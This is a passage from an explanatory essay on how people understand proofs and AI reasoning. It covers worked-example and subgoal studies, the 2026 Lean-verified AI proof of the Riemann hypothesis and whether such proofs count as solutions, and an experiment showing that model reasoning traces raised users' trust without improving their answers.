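Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Students who read the top-down layout wrote better summaries of the calculus proof but gave worse answers about an example in the primes proof. The layout did not improve answers about single steps. It helped with one kind of question about the whole proof, but there was no sign that it helped students use the method elsewhere. The experiment had no delayed test, so it is unknown whether the improvement in summaries lasted.

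The gain in summaries is hard to interpret because the top level of a structured proof is itself a summary. Students may have recognised what they had read without grasping how the details supported it. The loss on the example question may also be exaggerated. The correct option worked through the case of 3, 7, 11 and 19 in the same order as the ordinary proof, so readers of that proof may have recognised it more easily. On these results, the two groups took away somewhat different things, and neither layout was better overall.

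Interviews with 18 other students suggested some reasons. Fourteen complained that the top-down proofs jumped around, so they had to remember a claim from one level while looking for its justification on another. This was the difficulty Descartes described, and it arose in a layout meant to solve the one Poincaré described. Some students liked the opening summary, but more so in the calculus proof, where they knew the technique. One said that the summary of the primes proof made no sense until he had read the next level. Understanding MYCIN's rules also depended on the reader's background, since a doctor could supply reasons that a student could not.

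The students' ratings of their own understanding did not reflect these results. For the primes proof, 52% of those with the ordinary layout gave their understanding the highest rating, compared with 48% and 52% of the two groups with the top-down layout. Fewer than half of the students in each group answered the transfer question correctly.

### Saying what a group of steps is for

A less drastic change keeps the steps in order and shows which ones belong together. Catrambone (1994) tried this with worked examples in probability in *Improving examples to improve transfer to novel problems*. He called the purpose of a group of steps its subgoal.

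In one example, scientists choose at random from 11 computers, in alphabetical order. What is the probability that the first three get the computers with the lowest, second lowest and third lowest serial numbers? One group of participants saw a solution that put numbers into a formula:

1 / (11 × 10 × 9) = 1/990.

The other group saw the same formula and then a second approach, which gave the probability of each scientist's choice on a separate, labelled line: 1/11 for the first, 1/10 for the second and 1/9 for the third. Multiplying these also gives 1/990. Catrambone expected this layout to teach the subgoal of finding the probability of each event.

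Both groups did well on a new problem that they could solve by repeating the steps. The more interesting test was a problem where the steps had to change. Seventeen coat hooks hang in a school hall and each child picks one at random. What is the probability that the seven tallest children get the seven hooks nearest the classroom door, in any order? The first of the tall children has seven acceptable hooks out of 17, the next has six out of 16, and so on:

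7/17 × 6/16 × 5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13 × 2/12 × 1/11.

The old formula always has a numerator of 1, so it gives the wrong answer. Participants who had seen the separate lines were more likely to get the numerators right. They were not reliably better when the problem instead reversed the roles of people and objects. In terms of the proof model, subgoals improved transfer but made no difference to repeating the steps. Catrambone's finding does not show how long the improvement lasts.

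The comparison has a weakness, because participants in the subgoal group saw an extra method as well as clearer labels, and that method happens to work for coat hooks. Later studies of labels have had uneven results. FORRT's *Improving problem solving with subgoal labels in expository text and worked examples*, a page in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat a later subgoal experiment. That attempt had mixed results, and the effect on problem solving differed between programming, chemistry and statistics. *The curious case of loops* pooled results from several groups of programming students and found the best performance in the group that received labels and then practised on problems that differed more from the examples, and in the group that wrote its own labels.

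This second group was doing something close to self-explanation. *Retrieval Practice in Stepwise Worked Examples Improves Learning* (2025), an experiment on memory, also supports having readers take an active part. It reports that prompts to recall material while studying an example one step at a time led to better scores a week later. Scores rose with how much students recalled during study, but not with how long they studied.

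Asking students for explanations does not always help, however. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, found that worked examples have a medium-sized benefit, but that adding prompts to explain them may not be worthwhile. This does not quite contradict the Loughborough results, where students learned a general way of reading instead of answering prompts about particular examples. It does suggest that a system that simply asked its users "why?" after every step could help them less than expected.

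### From students to people who want an answer

Teachers have begun to use AI with both methods. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Subgoal Labels* (2026), a guide for teachers, suggests having generative AI write the labels. The University of Warwick's *SE-Coach* describes an AI tutor that questions students about each statement in a proof and gives feedback on their explanations. It cites the experiments by Hodds and colleagues as support for the tutor, but the students in those experiments worked through slides or a booklet and received no feedback. Feedback could correct students who explain a line wrongly, but it could also have the drawback of e-Proofs if students come to wait for the tutor's explanation.

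Someone who asks a model for an answer probably differs from these students most in motive. The students read the proofs as volunteers in a study or during a course, and their task was to understand them. Left to themselves, even mathematics students read proofs quickly. Hodds and colleagues cite earlier research in which students rarely spent more than two minutes evaluating an argument, and some did not think it was their job to clear up their own confusion. A user has often asked the model in order to avoid working through the problem, and self-explanation would require some of that work.

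Forgetting matters less to some users than to students. If someone needs to check one answer today, it may not matter that a helpful commentary leaves them remembering less two weeks later, and e-Proofs did no harm on the immediate test. An engineer who will face a similar problem next month is more like a student, so the results on memory and transfer are a reason to prefer steps that leave the engineer something to work out.

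Proofs are also unusually well suited to self-explanation. Each line follows from earlier lines, definitions and known theorems, so a reader who knows the subject can usually work out a missing reason. Hodds and colleagues expected self-explanation to work especially well on proofs for this reason. They contrast proofs with biology texts, where much of the content is fact. If a model's reasoning trace includes the claim that two medicines are safe together, careful reading will not supply the reason, and the user has to look it up. The trace may also be tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas the proof about triadic primes was nine lines.

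Finally, the students could take for granted that the proof was correct, so they could treat a puzzling line as something they had not yet understood and keep looking for the reason behind it. A user who reads a model's answer the same way may invent a justification for a faulty step.

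## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: every step checked before anyone understood it

In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in their subject. Computers had confirmed every inference, but nobody could yet explain the whole argument, including the mathematician who released it. Mathematicians therefore couldn't rely on someone else having understood the proof first, as students do when they trust the proofs in their textbooks.

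### What the hypothesis states

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a good formula estimates how many there are up to a given size. Up to one million, it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the size, which is 1,000 for one million. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this as the best possible limit on the error.

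Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For any *s* greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + ...

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to the complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. A zero is a point where the function equals 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are called trivial. The hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have real part ½, which puts them on one vertical line. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error in the estimated count of primes. A zero to the right of the line would add a wave that eventually grows larger than the hypothesis allows.

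### A proof released as code

The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs, counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines of code in the release, which came with a four-page note instead of a paper. Alpöge explained in the note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document nobody could read.

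Reports differ on how long that document would have been. Landymore (2026) writes in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, then said three days later that this was a joke and that he had deliberately made the text as long as he could. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge has not posted the document, so nobody else can check. Neither figure is a good guide to how long the argument needs to be, because on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof roughly 150 times shorter.

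Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs together with software that checks them. Its users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. In Lean, the proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² can look like this:

```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
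  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem. The last two lines are the two parts of the induction, which starts here from an empty sum. In the last line, `ih` is the assumption about *k*, and `ring` makes Lean do the algebra. Lean expands these commands into a complete chain of inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference against fixed logical rules. The kernel accepts this proof although nothing in it corresponds to the picture of L-shaped borders that makes the result easy to understand. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the same kind of proof but about three million times longer.

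### Four checks, and what people had to understand

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after the release. They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

| Check | What people did | What they had to understand |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had vetted the definition in Mathlib | The hypothesis, and how Lean treats functions |
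| The code compiles | Dozens of people rebuilt it without errors | How to run the software |
| The code proves that statement | Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs compared it with Alpöge's theorem | What the programs compare |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it | Logic and the design of the checkers |

Only the first check needed much knowledge of number theory, and none of the four required anyone to grasp the argument.

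The first check is harder than it looks. Mathlib's definition requires every complex number *s* where the zeta function equals 0 to have real part ½, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* = 1. A mathematician would not normally mention 1, because the zeta function has no value there. But Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has a value at 1 that nobody deliberately chose. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the formal statement depended on this value. If the value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unconnected with primes. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current definition excludes 1 anyway.

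*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives a simpler example of the same danger. Fermat's last theorem states that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If the formal version allows *a* to be 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ disproves it, and a checker will correctly accept the disproof.

The generalised hypothesis needs a closer reading because its three formal statements came with Alpöge's release, not from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. Two of them depend on a strict inequality, which limits them to zeros with a positive real part. If they also covered zeros with real part 0, they would be false, because they would include a whole column of zeros off the critical line.

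There is another way to test the main statement. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connected Alpöge's theorem to inequalities that do not mention zeros, using equivalences that had already been proved on paper by Robin and Lagarias and that others had formalised. Lagarias's inequality involves only the divisors of a whole number *n*. Write *H* for 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every *n*, the divisors of *n* add up to no more than

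*H* + *e*^*H* ln *H*.

For *n* = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, which is less than the formula's value of about 12.8. An error in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would probably have broken the connection with this inequality, so the result gives people who don't know Lean a reason to trust the definition.

The other three checks guard against different failures. A file can compile and still prove nothing if, for example, its writer adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and derives it in one line. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) therefore lists the assumptions behind the main theorems, which are only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another stopped on five files when it reached its step limit, then accepted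 them after Sutherland raised the limit. Two checkers come with formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound.

The experts who vetted Mathlib's definition did not know anyone would use it this way. Fukui calls them the effective referees of Alpöge's theorem. That seems right about whether he proved the correct statement, but they had no view on his argument, because it did not exist yet.

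### What a digestion adds to a correct result

Two other AI results of 2026 were easier for people to work through. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. The full hypothesis puts the limit at ½. OpenAI announced the proof on 6 October among 377 results. By 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that specialists had worked through it.

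The specialists learned several things beyond the fact that the proof was correct. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected old ones. Alexander Dunn described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł said that most of the known consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Like the doctors who could supply the reasons behind MYCIN's rules, Dunn and Radziwiłł already knew much of what the steps left out, since the proof relied partly on techniques they had pioneered.

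The other result is short enough to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each calculated by a polynomial. Suppose such a map is invertible near every point, so that inputs close to each other always give different outputs. The conjecture states that the map must then be invertible as a whole. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, record that Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. In three variables, it is:

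```
first output:   (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
second output:  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third output:   2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map is not invertible as a whole. It is invertible near every point because its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Anyone who knows calculus can check the determinant, and Ramos and colleagues also confirmed the result in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

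A reader who has done these calculations has followed every step and knows that the conjecture is false, but probably doesn't know why the example works. Terence Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog to find out. The determinant could have contained more than a thousand terms besides the constant, and all of them cancel. Tao remarks that the construction looks like a massive miracle when presented this way.

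His explanation starts with multiplying polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and the same cubic can come from three different pairs:

- (*t* − 1) × (*t*² − 5*t* + 6)
- (*t* − 2) × (*t*² − 4*t* + 3)
- (*t* − 3) × (*t*² − 3*t* + 2)

All three equal (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3). If each pair is an input and the cubic is the output, three inputs share one output, as the three points do in the counterexample.

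But near any one pair, we can recover the input from the output. Suppose we start with the first pair and change it slightly, so that the roots of the cubic become 1.01, 2 and 3. The linear polynomial must now be *t* − 1.01, because the other two roots are too far away. This works as long as the linear polynomial doesn't share a root with the quadratic and we fix the scale of the two polynomials, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

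The remaining step is to cut the pairs down to a three-dimensional set that polynomials can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao sorts the possible cuts into three types and shows by calculation that one of them works. He says he doesn't have a fully satisfying geometric explanation of why it works.

The digestion explains why three points collide, why the map is still invertible near each point, and which part remains surprising, though it does not make the counterexample any more certain. A reader who knows this could ask whether products of other polynomials give more counterexamples, a question that would be hard to think of from the three formulas alone. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen instead used simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they consider the coefficients still unexplained. Tao's construction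 does produce the coefficients through algebra, but some readers will want a better explanation.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Mathematicians disagreed about whether a proof that nobody understood counted as a solution. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, had already argued that it did not. They were writing in September about OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and returned to the subject after Alpöge's release in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

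1. "Proof" has two meanings. A logical proof is a chain of deductions that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use.
2. Mathematicians want certainty from a proof, but they also want to know what makes the theorem true.
3. In the past the two kinds of proof tended to come together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of its main ideas.
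4. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.
5. A real solution needs both, so a Lean proof by itself gives an answer to the problem and not a solution.

Most mathematicians could probably accept the first four premises. The fifth is harder to assess, because it is partly a decision about how to use the word "solution". De Toffoli and Duede support it by pointing out that other people can't build on ideas they have not been given. They also say that proofs are special because each mathematician can, in principle, check one without relying on anyone's word.

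This second consideration seems weaker. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks on Alpöge's proof by following Sutherland's instructions, which require about 100 gigabytes of memory. They will learn only that a program accepted the file, and will still depend on the people who wrote the program and vetted the definition. But mathematicians who read an ordinary paper also depend on theorems from other fields that they have not checked, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

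A proof is also useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have spent decades proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and these now hold without the condition. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers but could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Anyone can now rely on that guarantee without reading Alpöge's code. Researchers trying to explain why the hypothesis is true also no longer have to worry that it is false.

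Formal checking can even improve understanding, as it did for Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist. He had written a sixty-page paper on magic squares, which are grids of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. He claimed to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought this unlikely and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. When Fukui tried, Lean rejected one step, without explaining the mistake, until he wrote down a claim that the paper had passed over. He had shown that certain polynomials were not squares of other polynomials, but he needed to know that their values were never square numbers. The first does not imply the second, since *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square number, when *t* = 0.

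De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof is an important contribution, and they also describe the opposite problem. William Thurston's work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces contained major insights, but two other mathematicians complained that his incomplete proofs hindered people who wanted to build on those insights. On balance, the argument shows that Alpöge's release lacked something mathematicians have good reason to want, but not that the triumph was empty.

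The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a related objection in 1979. Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are enough for any map, by reducing the problem to a finite set of cases and having a computer check them. Tymoczko thought a proof should be surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and be convinced by it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof, so accepting the theorem meant trusting that the machine had worked properly, which is closer to trusting an experiment than to following a proof.

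The experimental part of the objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because several teams wrote their checkers separately and a fault would have to affect all of them in the same way to go undetected. But the proof was much less surveyable than Appel and Haken's. Their readers could understand the plan and see why checking the cases would settle the theorem, whereas Alpöge's readers started without a written account of the argument. Sernau's shorter version suggests that some of the difficulty came from the way Claude and Alpöge first wrote the proof, but even that version would fill more than 2,000 pages at fifty lines to a page.

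### How far readers have got

In the August essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides problem solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. He calls the last stage canonicalization. It can involve finding the most natural form of the theorem, replacing the first proof with a better one and teaching the result from textbooks. He considers it the slowest stage and probably the most valuable, and he expects AI to help with it least.

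Alpöge's proof passed the first two stages within about a day of its release. It was still incomplete by Tao's standard, because he holds that authors should not publish a result, even a computer-verified one, until they can give experts a clear talk about it.

Work on the third stage began immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the Lean code, divides the argument into three parts, which concern a weighted sum over the primes minus its expected value.

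1. **The estimate.** Certain combinations of these sums stay below a limit only slightly larger than the square root of *x*. They do so throughout long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches however far out one looks.
2. **No zeros on the right.** A zero to the right of the line would push the sum above this limit somewhere in those stretches, so there can't be one.
3. **No zeros on the left.** The zeros mirror each other across the line, so if there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

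The second and third parts use methods that number theorists know well. The difficulty is in the first, which depends on chains of about √*x* theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chains.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a working draft written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that bound to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a much shorter derivation, which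 also leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved.

Readers of these guides can summarise the argument and say what each part is for, but they would fail a classroom comprehension question about why the central inequality holds. For that they must still rely on the Lean proof. They have some of the understanding that people who read a proof line by line often lack, but computers have followed the steps for them.

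AI may speed up the remaining work, though Tao gives reasons to read AI-written guides with care. He finds that they often explain trivial points at length and the new ideas only briefly. A very polished text can also make it difficult to tell which parts were hard. In a human author's paper, an apology or an unusually careful lemma is often a sign that the reader should slow down. Rubinstein's guide at least has a section listing what remains to be written up.

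People also need a reason to do this work. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have traditionally earned it for proving open problems. Even without such credit, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a public collaboration to write a version of the proof that people can read, three days after the communities certified it. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

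## Solving logic questions with the model's reasoning on screen

Unlike mathematicians who read the guides to Alpöge's proof, people who ask a model for help with an ordinary problem usually don't know whether the answer is correct. They may use the reasoning on screen to decide whether to accept it. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining Too Much?* that seeing the reasoning made people trust the model more but did not improve their answers.

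### Three versions of the same task

The 559 participants, all in the United States, each solved ten questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One question was which of five statements is most like Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. The best choice is that jumbo shrimp may not be very big, because in both statements the adjective in a familiar phrase turns out not to fit. Such questions need no legal knowledge, but nobody can check the answers with a calculator or by looking up a fact.

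Each question appeared beside a chat window. Participants had to send the model at least one message per question and could send as many as they liked. What they saw depended on their group:

- **Answer only.** The final answer from GPT-5, an OpenAI model.
- **Full trace.** The whole reasoning trace from another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, followed by a button that revealed its final answer.
- **Summary trace.** A summary of GPT-5's reasoning, followed by its answer in the same message.

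After each question, participants gave their own answer and moved a slider to show how confident they were. At the end, they estimated how many of the ten questions they had got right. Fernandes and colleagues had chosen questions on which both models scored five out of ten, so anyone who copied all of a model's answers would also score five.

The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions and methods in advance. They predicted that traces would raise scores and that people who saw summaries would judge their own performance most accurately, but neither prediction came true.

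| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The full-trace group scored reliably lower than the other two, whose scores were about the same. All three groups thought they had done much better than they had. Both kinds of trace raised trust by about a fifth of a point.

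### Measuring how well people judge themselves

Overestimation is a person's estimated score minus their actual score, so a participant who gets six questions right and thinks she got eight has an overestimation of 2. The study's averages were 1.74 with the answer only, 2.44 with the full trace and 1.96 with the summary. Only the difference between the answer-only and full-trace averages was statistically significant.

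Overestimation does not reveal whether Ana knew which of her answers were doubtful. The Brier score does take this into account, because it uses her confidence in each answer. Write *c* for her confidence as a fraction, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = the average of (*c* − *y*)² over all the questions.

A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. Suppose Ana was 90% confident in five answers and 70% confident in the other five:

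| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Sum of (*c* − *y*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 70% | 2 | 3 | 2 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 1.65 |

The total is 2.50, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.25. Ana would have got the same score by leaving the slider at 50% for every question, since each would then contribute 0.5² = 0.25. Her confidence was somewhat informative, averaging 83% when she was right and 75% when she was wrong. But it averaged 80% overall, while she got only 60% of the questions right, and this overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

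The real participants did a little worse than Ana. The average Brier scores were 0.289 with the answer only, 0.342 with the full trace and 0.296 with the summary. People were on average only about five to seven percentage points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. This gap did not differ reliably between the groups, so no format clearly helped people tell which answers to doubt.

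The full-trace group's poor results on these measures seem to come mostly from lower scores rather than higher confidence. Suppose Ana gets one more question wrong, one she was 70% sure of, but her confidence and estimated score stay the same. Her overestimation rises from 2 to 3 and her Brier score from 0.25 to 0.29. In the study, the full-trace group's average confidence in their answers was 81.1%, against 80.7% with the answer only, and the two groups' estimates of their scores were practically identical. At 80% confidence, a wrong answer adds 0.60 more to the total than a right one, so a score lower by 0.72 questions raises the Brier score by about 0.043, which is most of the 0.053 difference. People who saw the full trace did worse without noticing, and the next question is why their scores were lower.

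### Why the full-trace group may have scored lower

The full trace came from a different model because OpenAI provides only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues chose questions on which the two models scored the same, but one model may still write less clearly or make more convincing mistakes. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, and two models that do equally well on ten test questions may not be equally good at discussing them. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the result applies to a model of this kind, with openly published weights and a long trace.

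*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* took all its answers and traces from one model, DeepSeek R1. Participants correctly judged whether an answer was right 53.8% of the time when they saw it alone, 56.2% with a summary and 60.4% with the full trace. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance, and judging an answer is a different task from solving a question with a chatbot. Still, the study found no sign that a full trace makes people worse at judging answers when the model stays the same.

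The button also complicates the comparison. The researchers hid the answer behind it so that participants would read the trace and try to reach an answer themselves. They argue that this should have helped, which makes the lower scores more striking. An earlier paper in *Psychological Science*, *Harder Than You Think*, gives this view some support, though only for self-assessment. In its eight experiments with 2,440 people, calibration was better when help was delayed or people had to choose to receive it. But the button could have lowered scores, because someone who never pressed it, or who had lost patience by the end of a long trace, may have got less help than someone who saw the answer at once. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect comes from the reasoning itself.

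Whether traces hurt depends mostly on the choice of questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 LSAT questions correctly, so a set of ten on which it misses five is very unusual. Fernandes and colleagues had a good reason to choose such a set, since copying a model that is always right would look like excellent judgment. But if a trace makes people follow the model more closely, it moves their scores towards the model's own score. That score was 5 out of 10 in this study, but it would be close to 10 on ordinary LSAT questions, where the same trace would appear to help.

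Participants' accounts of how they worked suggest this may have happened. In the full-trace group, 35% described using the model mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. One participant wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested".

The estimates also look more reasonable because participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions that were difficult for GPT-5. Someone who knew the model's usual record on the LSAT could sensibly expect to get eight out of ten with its help. An estimate near eight may therefore reflect a fair view of the model as well as a poor view of one's own performance.

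### What the summary changed

Comparing the summary with the answer alone is more informative, because both came from GPT-5 and neither group had to press a button. The summary group scored 0.07 of a question lower. With groups of this size, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 of a question to a gain of about 0.2, so the summary probably made little difference to scores on these questions. The summary group did enjoy the system more, rating how interesting and exciting it was at 1.31 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.73 for the group that saw only the answer. They also trusted it more, even though GPT-5 had done no better on the questions.

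Even this comparison is flawed, because the researchers asked only the people who had seen reasoning, after every question, how useful they found it and whether it matched the model's answer. Answering these questions ten times might by itself have made people trust the system more. The summary group took an average of 59 minutes to complete the study, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, presumably in part because of these ratings.

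Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a very different result. They gave people ten LSAT questions along with GPT-5's answers, six of which were right. People who saw only the answers got 48.5% right, while people who also saw the model's explanations got 72.5%, well above the model's 60%. The 24-point difference is too large to dismiss, even with only 20 people in each group.

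Both results may be correct. People who saw only the model's answers did worse than they would have by copying them in Cohen and colleagues' study, but better in Fernandes and colleagues', so the second group may have needed explanations less. The model's mistakes may also have been easier to spot in one study than in the other. A careful reader can catch an explanation that depends on an assumption the question rules out, but an explanation whose every step looks reasonable gives the reader no added reason to doubt the answer.

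### Mistaking easy reading for understanding

Fernandes and colleagues explain people's inflated views of themselves through processing fluency, or how easily a person takes in information. People judge whether they understand something partly by how easily they can read it. Traces often consist of tidy, confident sentences, so a reader may read one easily and feel that they have worked through the problem. One participant wrote that the model "guided me step by step" and made them surer of their choices.

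Frank Keil's finding that people overrate their grasp of how things work goes back to experiments he published with Leonid Rozenblit in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
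3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these worked, with each step causing the next.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something works. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People usually realize at once when they can't name a capital, but someone who has used zippers all their life may not notice that they don't know how the teeth lock until they have to explain it.

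A person who reads a trace may never reach that point, because the model has already supplied the explanation. The reader may also mistake seeing an explanation for being able to give one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly suggests that people may think they know what they can easily get from search engines and AI.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants, however, were judging familiar objects and had not just read a fluent text. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a more closely related experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Among 301 people, longer explanations from a language model raised confidence in its answers without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the fluency account, but people might also have taken length as a sign that the model had worked carefully.

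To test their account, Fernandes and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They tested whether trust or hedonic appeal (ratings of how interesting and exciting the system was) linked seeing a trace to overestimating one's score. Seeing a trace raised hedonic appeal by 0.45 standard deviations. With trust held constant, each standard deviation of hedonic appeal was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect through hedonic appeal of about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly 0.14 of a question. Trust made no reliable contribution once the analysis included hedonic appeal.

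People who enjoyed the system more tended to overestimate themselves more, but the analysis can't show that enjoyment was the cause. The researchers controlled who saw a trace, but not who enjoyed it. They asked about enjoyment after the last question, when people who believed they had done well had reason to rate the system higher. Trust and hedonic appeal were also closely correlated (0.65), so their effects are difficult to separate. And the summary had no significant overall effect on overestimation, so there was little for either trust or hedonic appeal to explain.

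Hedonic appeal doesn't measure fluency. Ratings were just as high for full traces as for summaries, though about one in ten people in the full-trace group described the traces as a burden. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to "dumb it down". A better test would compare traces of the same length and content, some written smoothly and others awkwardly.

Based on their account, Fernandes and colleagues recommend making traces less fluent, for instance by removing phrases that imply humanlike thinking. That seems sensible because these phrases don't help readers check the reasoning. It is more doubtful that making a text harder to read would help. Psychologists reported that people made fewer mistakes on a reasoning test printed in a barely legible font, but the result failed to replicate.

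### Asking users to reason first

Fernandes and colleagues are more hopeful about a different change, in which the system would ask users for their own approach or tentative answer while the model is working, perhaps just with "What do you think?" Users would then have something to compare with the model's reasoning. This resembles the self-explanation training that helped students with proofs, except that users would reason for themselves before reading the explanation.

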